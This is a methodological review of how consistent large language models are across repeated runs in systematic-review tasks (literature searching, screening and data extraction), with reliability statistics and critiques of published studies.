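ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between runs)

If a model's quality scores have a variance of 3 between studies and 2 between runs on the same study, the ICC of a single run is 3 / 5 = 0.60. Averaging five runs divides the run variance by five, so the ICC of the average is 3 / 3.4 = 0.88. Geijer and colleagues urge authors to state whether they used the single-run or the averaged ICC.

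*Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of measure matters. Four models scored 122 patient summaries written by medical students, giving each summary four scores from 0 to 2 and two scores of 0 or 1. Each model ran five times at temperature zero under each of four prompts. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, had ICCs between 0.88 and 0.92, which look excellent, but its Fleiss kappa was only 0.32 to 0.52.

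Stadler and colleagues calculated the ICC for the average of five runs, whereas Fleiss' kappa describes individual runs. The single-run ICC is ICCₖ / (k − (k − 1) × ICCₖ), where ICCₖ is the value for the average of k runs. This gives 0.88 / (5 − 4 × 0.88) = 0.59 for the lowest value and about 0.70 for the highest, which removes much of the gap between the two measures. Much of the rest probably arises because the ICC penalises a two-point difference more than a one-point difference, while Fleiss' kappa treats both as equal disagreement.

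Stadler and colleagues suggest instead that such gaps arise when a model's scoring scale is offset from the human experts' scale. But both coefficients compare the model's five runs only with each other, and an offset shared by all five would not change the differences between them.

The ICC also depends on how much scores vary between items. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test for AI agents. The ICC was 0.56 on the easiest level and 0.30 on the hardest, where they call single-run results essentially unreliable. Yet their variances imply that two runs differed in correctness on about 16% of the easiest questions and only 9% of the hardest. The ICC was lower on the hardest level because the model got nearly all of those questions wrong, so its scores varied little between questions.

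Extracted sample sizes can range from 20 to 20,000. The variance between studies is then so large that the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can be close to 1 even if the model misreads many of the numbers slightly. The share of values that match exactly and the size of the largest differences are better measures. A simple correlation is worse than the ICC because it equals 1 even if every number in the second run is ten higher than in the first.

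### Comparing free text

Two runs can give the same answer in different words, so *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* calculates one agreement rate for the full text and another for the answer in that text. Full-text agreement can be 0% even when answer agreement is 100%.

The reasons behind an answer are harder to compare. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) used LLMs to check whether workplace documents followed written instructions. Software extracted the main evidence, such as a word count or a quoted phrase, from each explanation and converted it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then grouped similar embeddings and measured agreement as the largest group's share of all runs. The yes-or-no verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but agreement on the reasons fell to about 19% for instructions that required counting. In a systematic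 review, runs might likewise all exclude a paper but give different reasons.

Measured agreement depends on how similar two explanations must be to count as the same. Shergadwala set a strict threshold so that "155 words" and "156 words" would fall into different groups. A looser threshold would have produced higher agreement. Embeddings can also place "melatonin lengthened sleep" close to "melatonin did not lengthen sleep" because their wording is so similar.

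An AI judge (an LLM that evaluates text) can in principle catch the "not", but its verdicts vary too. For each of 29 questions, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same question. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of these differences may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, which makes this a hard test.

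Newer LLM judges can be more consistent. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models re-mark 15 law-exam answers at temperature zero with three seeds. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

An inconsistent judge can make reports seem to differ more than they do. Suppose two reports are identical, and a judge checks each one separately for 100 findings that both contain. If it wrongly marks a finding as missing 5% of the time, at random, the reports will appear to differ on about 9.5 findings. A team can measure this effect by giving the judge the same report twice.

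### How many runs and records are enough?

Perfect agreement in a small test is weak evidence of stability. If two runs disagree on each record with probability r, the chance of no disagreements in n independent records is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for r of about 3/n. A test of 20 records with no disagreements is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% (the approximation gives 15%), and a test of 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. If the runs disagree on some records, an exact binomial calculation gives the upper limit, which is about 4.7% for one disagreement in 100 records. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies an exact binomial limit to errors by AI judges.

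The relevant sample size may be much smaller than the number of records screened. If two runs agree on all 1,000 records and keep the same 50, the upper 95% confidence limit on the disagreement rate is about 0.3% for all records but about 6% for records like those 50.

Extra runs don't make up for having few records. Ten runs on 100 records give 4,500 pairwise comparisons but cover only 100 records. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate that, if 35% of cases are positive, estimating an agreement rate of about 80% to within five percentage points requires 121 cases with five raters and 95 with eight. Mustahsan and colleagues likewise recommend using more items with fewer runs each when estimating average accuracy on a fixed budget. In their example, four runs on each of 100 items give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of ten items.

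More runs help identify unstable records. If the model keeps a record with probability 0.9, two runs disagree on it only 18% of the time, while five runs show at least one disagreement 41% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement.

Published recommendations for the number of runs vary because they have different aims. Yagubyan found that the majority result from 11 trials matched the majority result from all 50 with 95% probability on average, which is relevant to voting between runs. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the ICC stabilized after 8 to 16 runs on most tasks and after about 32 on the hardest. On the hardest tasks, it fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. At least part of that fall comes from their formula, which counts some of the variation between runs as variation between questions when there are few runs.

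*Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) settled on 50 runs for a stable average score. The spread of such an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the spread takes four times as many runs. The choice of 50 therefore reflects how much remaining variation is acceptable.

A badly designed test can also make results look stable whatever the data. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports such an error in its own analysis, which looked for the number of runs after which the average stayed close to the final average. Because the average of all the runs is the final average, the test could never show that the results had failed to settle. The runs must also be separate. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns about caching, in which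 software returns a stored reply to a repeated request. The runs would then agree perfectly even though the model had answered only once.

### Agreement with a reference answer

Disagreement between runs limits their average accuracy. In the example of 1,000 records, the runs disagree on 40, and one of them must be wrong on each of those. Their average accuracy therefore cannot exceed 98%, and it could be much lower, because both runs can be wrong on records where they agree.

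Stadler and colleagues measured agreement between runs separately from agreement with experts. With the simplest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 had a Fleiss kappa of 1.00 across its five runs but matched the experts' scores only 59% of the time. Mistral Large had a kappa of 0.66 and matched them 76% of the time.

Agreement with a reference also varies from run to run. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) compared ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash with human coding. Kappa ranged from 0.363 to 0.468, so a single run could have made the model look better or worse than it usually was.

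## Do AI searches find the same studies twice?

As with screening, a comparison of two searches should measure how much their results overlap. The overlap depends on whether the AI tool writes a query for a database to run or picks the papers itself.

### A visible query and a hidden ranking

A Boolean query joins search terms with AND, OR and NOT. Given "melatonin AND (night shift OR shift work)", a database returns every record that matches, and anyone who has the query can run it again. They can also find out why a study is missing. For example, a trial whose record describes the work schedule only as "rotating rosters" matches neither term in the brackets.

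In a natural-language search, the user types a question such as "Does melatonin help night-shift nurses sleep?" The tool ranks papers by estimated relevance and returns, say, the top 20 or the top 500. Users usually can't see how it ranks papers, what its index contains or why the list stops where it does. If a trial is missing from a list of 500, it may not be in the index, or it may have ranked 501st, just below the last paper's score. If it ranked 501st, a tiny change in the scores could include it next time and push another paper out.

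Boolean searches can vary too, and not only because databases grow. *Cross sectional analysis of clinical trials search results for cancer patients* reports that identical searches of ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, returned different numbers of studies within five minutes. *Irreproducibility in searches of scientific literature* tested identical search strings from different institutions and found that conventional platforms don't always give repeatable results. Human reviewers also report their searches badly. In *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, only 1% of the sampled reviews had fully reproducible searches for every database they used.

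### When an LLM writes the query

In 2023, Shuai Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write queries for PubMed, the main free database of medical papers, and measured how many relevant papers each query found. Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues tried to repeat the work in *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation* (2024). They ran each prompt with ten random seeds on three models and five seeds on two others. They also tested two models on their own machines. Of the 11,200 queries they requested, 346 failed to generate and 1,771 had misplaced parentheses.

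Staudinger and colleagues could not match the original figures and said their own results were "neither reproducible nor reliable" when they changed the seed. They warned that the seed settings from OpenAI and Mistral, a French AI company, did not guarantee identical output. But their main test used different seeds, so it measured how much results vary from seed to seed, not whether a fixed seed gives identical output.

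Even that effect is hard to isolate from their averages. With one prompt, GPT-3.5 found 21% of the relevant papers on average, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. That spread includes differences between review topics, some of which are harder to search for.

The original team disputed the findings in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2025). They pointed out that they had discarded malformed queries and asked ChatGPT again, whereas the 2024 study had kept queries that retrieved nothing. In a new test, they allowed up to 20 attempts per topic and accepted a query if PubMed returned between one and a million papers. The table shows average recall. The results in the 2024 and 2025 columns come from the same version of GPT-3.5.

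| Prompt | Original, 2023 | Rerun, 2024 | Authors' retest, 2025 | Human-written queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review topic only | 13% | 8% | 34% | 84% |
| Topic and an example query | 50% | 14% | 51% | 84% |
| Step-by-step instructions | 52% | 4% | 64% | 72% |

The last row comes from a different set of reviews. The retest closely matched the original only for the prompt with an example query.

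Random variation is unlikely to explain most of these gaps, because the teams differed in how they handled broken queries, formatted the output and chose examples. For the step-by-step prompt, the original team used the best available example, while Staudinger and colleagues used a random one. If "best" meant the one that gave the best results, a team starting a new review could not have identified it in advance.

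The 2025 retest doesn't show how much queries vary between runs, because Wang and colleagues used a single seed, 42. They also set the temperature to 1 so that a retry could produce a different query. These choices conflict if they sent the same seed with every request, because a seed that worked perfectly would have made every retry produce the same broken query.

A case from Staudinger and colleagues shows how much can change even with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. They asked versions of GPT-3.5 to write a search query on thyroid cancer found at autopsy, either as ordinary text or as JSON, a structured data format.

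| Source of query | Format | Papers returned | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human searcher | – | 198 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Text | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-1106 | Text | 78 | 35% |
| GPT-3.5-1106 | JSON | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-0125 | Text | 370 | 62% |
| GPT-3.5-0125 | JSON | 3 | 0% |

These differences reflect the model version and output format, not repeated runs of one system. The JSON query from GPT-3.5-1106 found just three papers, which is odd because it searched only for thyroid cancer and "autopsy", without the human searcher's further conditions. The software may have garbled the query before PubMed ran it.

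Later evidence on variation between runs is thin. Bourgeois and Ellingson compared ChatGPT's search strategies with a published one in 2025 and reported "poor reproducibility and recall", according to UBC Wiki's *Artificial intelligence (AI) Search Tools Used in Literature Reviews and Comprehensive Searching*. Newer models can write better queries. In the 2025 retest, OpenAI's o1 reached 65% recall with a prompt that gave GPT-4 31%, but higher average recall doesn't mean that a model will write the same query twice.

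A review team can make its search reproducible even if an LLM's queries vary. Suppose an LLM first suggests "melatonin AND (night shift OR shift work)" and on a second run adds "OR rotating roster". The team can test both queries on trials it already knows, choose the second and save it. A second team can then run the saved query in the database without the LLM. If the second team asked the LLM for a new query, it might get a different one, just as two librarians might write different queries for the same question.

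Saving the query also lets other people correct it. *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools* (Wills, 2026) describes how a second expert searcher normally reviews a strategy for errors before the team runs it. A saved query can still miss half the relevant papers, so it needs this review whether a person or an LLM wrote it. Wills thinks an LLM could help translate a query between databases, but expects checking the result to take about as long as translating it by hand.

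### Tools that write a new query each time

Some academic search products write a Boolean query in the background whenever a user asks a question. In *The reproducibility and interpretability of academic Ai search engines*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes repeating questions in three of these products.

| Tool | How it searches | How often the query changed |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science Research Assistant | An LLM writes a query and the database runs it | About 1 time in 5 |
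| Primo Research Assistant | An LLM writes ten versions of the question and joins them with OR; another model reorders the top 30 results | About 1 time in 5 |
| Scopus AI | The tool merges results from an LLM-written query and a semantic search | About 1 time in 2 |

These tests were informal, so the rates are rough. A changed query also doesn't always change the results, since an added synonym may match no new papers.

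All three tools display the Boolean query, but how much it helps a second team repeat the search varies. In Web of Science, Tay ran the displayed query through the ordinary search page and got the assistant's top eight results in the same order. A user can therefore save that query and rerun it without the assistant. In Primo, a user can tell from the saved query why a paper matched, but not why it ranked where it did. In Scopus AI, the query produces only part of the list, because the semantic search runs separately.

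Semantic search converts the question and each paper into lists of numbers called embeddings, then looks for papers whose embeddings are close to the question's. Comparing the question with every paper would be slow, so many systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only the most promising parts of the collection. Tay suggests that this approximation introduces randomness.

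*On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems (2025)* reports that the main approximate-search algorithms can return identical results on every run. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that an LLM answers from documents a search has found.) The paper also measures how embeddings change when a computer stores numbers with different precision. Semantic search can therefore be repeatable in principle if the provider keeps the index, embedding model and numerical settings fixed. But in a commercial product, the provider may change any of these, and an LLM may reword the question before the search.

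### Genuine papers, different lists

In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) tested four widely available AI tools in two ways. The tools either answered a natural-language request for papers or turned the request into a Boolean query, which Kudelka ran in Scopus, a large citation database. Kudelka recorded up to 20 results from each of sixteen runs, checked each paper's details and DOI (a permanent identifier), and compared the lists with one that a librarian had built from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar.

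The natural-language requests often produced too few papers, faulty references and little overlap with the librarian's list. Boolean queries gave more results that Kudelka could check, but the set of papers still changed between runs. A tool that writes a new query on each run can retrieve different papers even if Scopus executes every query perfectly, so this finding is consistent with saved queries being repeatable.

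Kudelka found that correct individual records did not guarantee a stable set. Suppose two runs each return 20 genuine, relevant papers but share only ten. Checking every DOI would reveal nothing wrong with either list, yet the runs share just 10 of 30 distinct papers, a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. Sixteen runs are too few to rank the tools by stability, because spreading them evenly over four tools and two methods allows only one comparison between repeated runs for each combination.

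Chatbots gave similarly inconsistent lists to different people. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), librarians sent the same two requests to six tools in August and September 2024, then asked for more articles. Most of the tools were very inconsistent between users. Across all the librarians and follow-up requests, ChatGPT gave 52 references to real articles, covering 29 different articles, so each article appeared fewer than twice on average. A PubMed query with a fixed end date would give everyone the same list.

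The librarians used a mix of free, paid and unspecified versions, so some of that inconsistency may come from differences between models. Most of these versions are now outdated. None of the references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, were fabricated, compared with 81% of the distinct references from ChatGPT. Newer chatbots may produce fewer fabricated references, but Kudelka's results show that this improvement alone would not make their lists repeatable.

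### Elicit's changing and incomplete results

Elicit, whose research tool can search for and screen papers, tells users that they "can't count on" getting the same answer twice. According to its help page, product updates and randomness in the underlying LLMs can change the answers, and the company sometimes adds randomness on purpose to produce a wider range of them. This variation may help someone exploring a subject, but it is a problem for a team that has to document a search.

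Updates can change the ranking even if nothing else varies. When Elicit evaluated a new version of its paper search, it compared the top ten results from the old and new versions on 399 user searches to see which papers were more relevant. A reviewer who returned after the update would be using a different search engine, even though its name was the same.

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tried Elicit on four completed reviews in early 2025. Elicit selected the 500 papers it rated most relevant and screened them. Lau and Golder could adjust the screening criteria but could not see the full search that had produced the 500, and they judged that step less transparent and reproducible than a database search. In one review, the same paper appeared twice among the 500. Elicit scored one copy 4.1 and excluded it, but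 scored the other 4.8 and included it.

Elicit's final lists contained between 25.5% and 69.2% of the eligible studies, with an average of 39.5%. Elicit rejected some eligible studies during screening, but its search had already missed others, as the initial 500 papers contained only about 47% to 77% of the eligible studies. Freezing the ranking would have made the lists repeatable, but it would not have added the missing studies.

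An unstable search can also be useful. For *Using artificial intelligence for systematic review* (2025), Bernard, Sagawa and colleagues searched Elicit in April 2023. Lau and Golder report that this search found only three of the 17 studies in an existing umbrella review (a review of reviews). It also found three eligible studies that the umbrella review had missed. Lau and Golder found such studies in all four of their cases. A team can add these papers to the results of a documented database search without making that search less repeatable.

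### What vendors now let users save

Elicit has moved towards this combination. In October 2025 it introduced keyword searches of its index, PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov. In its 2026 announcement *Elicit Systematic Review: Now Built for PRISMA 2020*, it concedes that semantic search is "less transparent and reproducible" and advises users to start with keyword searches, then add semantic ones. PRISMA is the main reporting guideline for systematic reviews. Elicit now records the searches a team runs and exports the search strategies with the finished report.

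Identical searches of ClinicalTrials.gov have returned different numbers of studies within minutes, so Elicit's description of its keyword searches as "100% reproducible" is too strong, at least for that registry. Elicit also reports that a single semantic search finds 95% of the studies included in 888 Cochrane reviews, a far higher share than Lau and Golder found. The product has changed since their test and can now gather up to 40,000 papers, so the two figures may come from very different searches. Neither figure measures whether a second search would return the same papers.

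An export of a semantic search can preserve the question, date, settings and list of results. A second team can then repeat the screening and every later stage from the same records. But the team can't tell from the list why an eligible study is missing, and running the question again may produce a different list.

Teams can measure that difference before they rely on a tool. FORRT, a group that promotes open and reproducible research, has published a worksheet in which learners run the same AI literature search three times, save the sources and log the test conditions. A team can then calculate the Jaccard similarity of each pair of lists and check whether the papers missing from some lists are eligible for its review.

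## Do repeated screening runs keep the same papers?

Once a team has saved its search results, every screening run starts from the same records, so any difference in which papers are kept comes from the screening. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had GPT-5.4 screen 1,131 records twice with the same prompt, files and settings. Each run found about 83% of the known eligible papers, but the decisions differed on 94 records.

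### Two runs of GPT-5.4

The records came from a scoping review, which maps a field instead of answering one narrow question. The review covered how people find meaning in each other's gaze. This topic is hard to screen for because some papers use eye tracking without examining social meaning, and others examine social meaning without describing it that way. The review lead first removed 4,160 records whose titles were clearly irrelevant. Screeners then marked each of the remaining 1,131 as "include", "unclear", "exclude" or "exclude, but useful for finding other papers". The first two labels meant keeping the record.

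Figalová and colleagues registered their plan before any screening began. The review lead screened all 1,131 records, and four trained student assistants divided the same records among themselves. In March 2026 the team added seven LLM runs using the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, with default settings and memory switched off. For the first GPT-5.4 run, they split the records into 12 files of up to 100 and uploaded each file in a new conversation. They repeated the procedure the next day.

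| | All records | Eligible papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs kept | 454 | 247 |
| Only the first run kept | 39 | 14 |
| Only the second run kept | 55 | 15 |
| Neither run kept | 583 | 40 |
| Total | 1,131 | 316 |

The first run kept 493 records. The second left out 39 of these and added 55 others, so the total rose by only 16, to 509. Among eligible papers, it left out 14 and added 15, so recall moved only from 82.6% to 82.9%. The two runs shared 247 eligible papers, but the same recall figures could result from any overlap between 207 and 261, so finding the actual overlap requires comparing the lists record by record.

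The two runs disagreed about as often on eligible papers (9%) as on other records (8%). A team using only one run would have missed at least 14 eligible papers that the other run kept. Both runs also missed the same 40 eligible papers, and comparing the runs cannot reveal those errors.

The cause of the 94 changes is unknown. The web interface gave the team no control over random sampling or the other requests on the server, and OpenAI could have changed something overnight without announcing it. The 94 changes may also be linked, because the model screened about 100 records in each conversation and an early difference could have affected later decisions.

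The two runs agreed on 91.7% of records and disagreed on the other 94. If the team had left in the 4,160 clearly irrelevant records and both runs had rejected them all, agreement would have been 98.2%, with the same 94 disagreements.

### Recall against an incomplete list

Someone has to read the full paper to determine whether a record is eligible. In this study, the review lead did so only for records kept by at least one of four screenings: the lead's own, the assistants', the first GPT-5.4 run or a Gemini 3 run. Together, these screenings kept 922 records. The team could not obtain 63 of the papers, and the lead read the other 859 and judged 316 eligible.

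Nobody read the papers behind the remaining 209 records. The first GPT-5.4 run rejected all 209, so if 20 of them were eligible, its recall would fall from 82.6% to 77.7%. There is some evidence that the list is incomplete. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of the 209. The review lead checked the abstracts of those 13 and found that 11 were clearly off topic but two needed a full reading.

The gap affects the two GPT-5.4 runs differently. Any eligible paper that the first run kept went forward for full reading automatically. An eligible paper that the second run kept but the first did not went forward only if a human screener or Gemini 3 had also kept it. The second run therefore kept at least 15 eligible papers that the first did not, and the two runs disagreed on at least 29 in total.

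### Submitting the records differently

The other LLM runs varied the model or the way the team submitted the records.

| Model | Submission | Records kept | Eligible papers found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Files of about 100 | 493 | 261 | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, repeat | Files of about 100 | 509 | 262 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Ten at a time | 503 | 252 | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | All at once | 391 | 211 | 66.8% |
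| Gemini 3 | Files of about 100 | 714 | 244 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3 | All at once | 667 | 209 | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Files of about 100 | 641 | 265 | 83.9% |

With GPT-5.4, submitting all the records at once kept 50 fewer eligible papers than the first file run, whereas repeating the file run changed the total by one. The team made only one all-at-once run per model, so the variation between such runs is unknown. They may well vary more than file runs, because a bad start can affect all 1,131 records in a single long conversation but at most 100 when the records are split across 12 conversations.

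Even if the gap recurred, batch size might not be the cause. Figalová and colleagues point out that input length, response length limits and the way the interface handles files could all have contributed. The ten-at-a-time run also found fewer eligible papers than the file runs, so smaller batches were not better in every respect.

The incomplete list of eligible papers favours the file runs, because two of them influenced which papers the review lead read. This bias cannot explain the whole gap for GPT-5.4. Its all-at-once run kept 27 records that nobody read in full, and even if all of them were eligible, the run would have found only 238 eligible papers, compared with 261 in the first file run. The Gemini 3 comparison is less certain, because its all-at-once run kept 123 such records and the gap was only 35 papers.

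A more controlled test shows that batch size alone can affect recall. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) gave four models 790 records from a Cochrane review of stem-cell treatment after heart attacks, 93 of them eligible. They kept the prompt and record order fixed, varied the number of records per request, and ran each combination ten times. GPT-5 mini's average recall was 99% with 100 records per request, 88% with 200 and 48% with 400. Gemini 2.5 Pro still reached 98% with all 790 at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash had its lowest recall, 85%, with one record per request and reached 98% with 200.

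Large batches also made GPT-5 mini less repeatable. The confidence interval that Fagerberg and colleagues report for batches of 400 implies a standard deviation between runs of about 13 percentage points, or 12 of the 93 eligible records. For batches of 100, the two ends of the interval were the same when rounded to two decimal places.

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, tracked whether individual screening decisions changed when they sent records in batches of 20 instead of one per request. Across five software-engineering reviews, the switch changed between 5.6% and 26.7% of decisions by Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and between 1.3% and 14.0% of those by GPT-5 mini.

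The researchers ran each condition once, so some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs. That is unlikely to be the main cause for Llama, because none of its 6,642 decisions changed when they added a sentence about the expected share of eligible papers to the batch prompt. The same addition changed up to 9.3% of GPT-5 mini's decisions in a single review, so random variation could account for more of its batch effect.

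In one of the five reviews, on the quality of code comments, batching raised Llama's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46, even though it changed 85 decisions from right to wrong and only 29 from wrong to right. F2 combines recall with precision (the share of kept papers that are eligible) and gives recall more weight, so finding a few more eligible papers raised the score more than wrongly keeping many ineligible ones lowered it.

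Changing the prompt can shift recall too. Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, tried 515 prompts on three older open-weight models and four medical reviews. The five prompts with the best balance of recall and precision had an average recall of 72% to 79%, while the five with the highest recall reached 98% to 99%. Each average covers 24 runs, so random variation is unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 points. The prompt with the highest recall told the model only that it was "a world-class clinical researcher" and how to format its answer. Screening with this prompt kept nearly every paper, including 91% of the ineligible ones.

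### Five rounds at temperature zero

Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026) found in *BEYOND ACCURACY* that setting the temperature to zero did not make every model repeatable. They gave 12 models from four providers the records of two software-engineering reviews, one with 126 papers and the other with 392, five times each. The models rated each paper from 1 to 7 on two inclusion criteria, and a paper stayed in if both ratings were at least 5.

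The table shows average accuracy and the standard deviation (SD) across the five rounds for seven of the models.

| Model | First review: accuracy | SD (points) | Second review: accuracy | SD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 2.7 | 83.1% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.9% | 0.7 | 83.5% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.6% | 2.2 | 78.0% | 1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 3.6 | 37.0% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.4% | 0 | 66.8% | 0 |
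| Claude 3 Haiku | 61.1% | 0 | 80.7% | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.1% | 0 | 67.6% | 0 |
| Excluding every paper | 61.1% | – | 67.6% | – |

Llama 3.2 3B had the same accuracy in all five rounds of both reviews, but excluding every paper would have been just as accurate. Claude 3 Haiku did no better than excluding every paper on the first review, and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse than that on the second. On the first review, GPT-4o's accuracy varied more between rounds than that of these three models, but it was far higher.

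For GPT-4.1 on the second review, the paper's text reports an SD of 0.05, or 5 points, but its detailed results list 0.005. The smaller figure fits the range printed beside it.

Hida and colleagues also measured agreement between rounds with AC2, the weighted version of AC1. It ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B. These values measure agreement on the ratings from 1 to 7, not on the final decisions. A change from 6 to 7 lowers AC2 but keeps the paper in the review, while a change from 4 to 5 may bring a paper in. Gemini's 0.55 therefore doesn't mean that it reversed 45% of its decisions.

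An SD of zero in accuracy does not prove that the decisions were identical, because accuracy stays the same if a model corrects one mistake and makes another. Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest case of repeatability here, because both its ratings and its accuracy matched across runs. The seeded models that Looareesuwan and colleagues tested were equally repeatable.

### Five runs in a commercial tool

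EasySLR, which sells screening software, has tested its own product with GPT-5 mini. Sharma, Kamboj and colleagues describe the test in *Reproducibility of AI Recommendations During Title-Abstract Screening*, a conference abstract from November 2026. Two of the four researchers work for the company. The team screened 1,523 records five times in a row, then five more times at four-hour intervals.

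| Decisions across five runs | Runs in a row | Runs four hours apart |
|---|---|---|
| All five match | 90.2% | 90.9% |
| Four to one | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Three to two | 4.7% | 3.6% |

Spacing out the runs made little difference. When GPT-5 mini was run repeatedly in a row, any two runs disagreed on an average of 4.9% of records, or about 74. The two GPT-5.4 runs disagreed on 8.3%, but the two tests used different records and criteria, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 mini is more stable.

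The abstract doesn't include how many records each run kept, so readers can't calculate how much the lists overlapped. Sharma and colleagues also don't say how many of the records that changed were eligible.

The paper also reports that three of the five runs gave identical decisions for every record. This would be impressive if the same three runs matched throughout. But if the three matching runs can differ from record to record, the result is guaranteed, because any five yes-or-no decisions include at least three that match.

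GPT-5.4, already available in March 2026, is the newest model in these repeated-run tests. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) included later models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The eight newer models were only slightly more accurate than seven older ones, averaging 0.365 compared with 0.347 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The study compared models with each other but did not rerun them, so it does not show whether newer models are more repeatable.

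### Which records change

In the EasySLR test, the changes between runs were concentrated in a small group of records. If all 1,523 records had been equally likely to change, the same rate of disagreement between pairs of runs would have produced three-to-two splits on about 0.6% of them. The actual figure was 4.7%, about eight times as high.

The GPT-5.4 results suggest that the records that changed between runs are mostly borderline. Of the records that both runs kept, 54% turned out to be eligible, compared with 31% of those that only one run kept and 7% of those that neither kept. The true figure for the last group could be higher because many of those papers went unread.

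Clearer criteria may leave fewer such records. Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, screened trials of drugs for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure or interest, in people with depression. They broke the eligibility criteria into narrow true-or-false questions, such as whether the study was a randomised trial, and refined the wording on 1,045 records. They then ran GPT-4o ten times at temperature zero on 73 papers that people had already included after reading them in full. Its only error in 730 decisions was to exclude one paper on one run. On average, two runs disagreed on about 0.3% of these papers, compared with 9% of the eligible papers in the gaze review.

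The two studies also differ in model, settings and subject, so the criteria may explain only part of that gap. Homiar and colleagues also screened 50 randomly chosen records ten times and saw no change in any decision to include or exclude. That is weaker evidence, because 50 records are few and most records in a random sample are easy to reject. The reasons for exclusion did change for some records. For example, GPT-4o sometimes rejected a study partly because its participants did not have depression and sometimes left that reason out. The study was excluded either way because it failed another criterion. If a study had failed only the depression criterion, the same change would have led GPT-4o to include it in some runs and exclude it in others.

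## Do extracted data and quality ratings stay the same?

In the screening test by Homiar and colleagues, GPT-4o sometimes reached the same decision for different reasons. Similarly, two data extraction runs can return the same value but cite different passages as evidence. The passages matter more at this stage because people use them to check the table.

### Seven reviews in Elicit

Elicit fills in a table with a row for each paper and a column for each field, such as the species studied. Users normally see supporting quotes from the paper and a short explanation next to each value. *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews* (Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the values, quotes and explanations stay the same. The papers tested came from seven published reviews in the life and environmental sciences, on topics such as how pesticides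 affect zebrafish and how artificial light affects melatonin in animals.

For each review, the team drew eight papers at random and used them to develop a prompt for each field. A field passed if Elicit got at least seven of the eight papers right within five rounds of rewording. In one early prompt, the team asked only whether a paper focused on a particular region, and Elicit answered correctly for four of the eight. In the final wording, they explained that the answer depends on the paper's aims and inclusion criteria, not on where its evidence came from, and Elicit got all eight right. Of the 90 fields the team tried, 70 passed, ten for each review.

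The team then ran the finished prompts on eight new papers per review. Only 48 of the 70 fields still met the standard. Other team members repeated this run from their own Elicit accounts, with the same prompts and files.

On 16 May 2025, before the team had analysed the results, Elicit announced that every column would now use its "high accuracy" algorithm. Until then, subscribers on the team's plan could use it for only one column per table. Lagisz repeated the whole extraction on 26 June. The team dropped three fields because of mistakes in setting up the reruns, leaving 536 values to compare.

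| Same as in the original run | From another account | After the algorithm change |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 476 (89%) | 412 (77%) |
| Supporting quotes | 200 (37%) | 51 (10%) |
| Stated reasoning | 158 (30%) | 0 |

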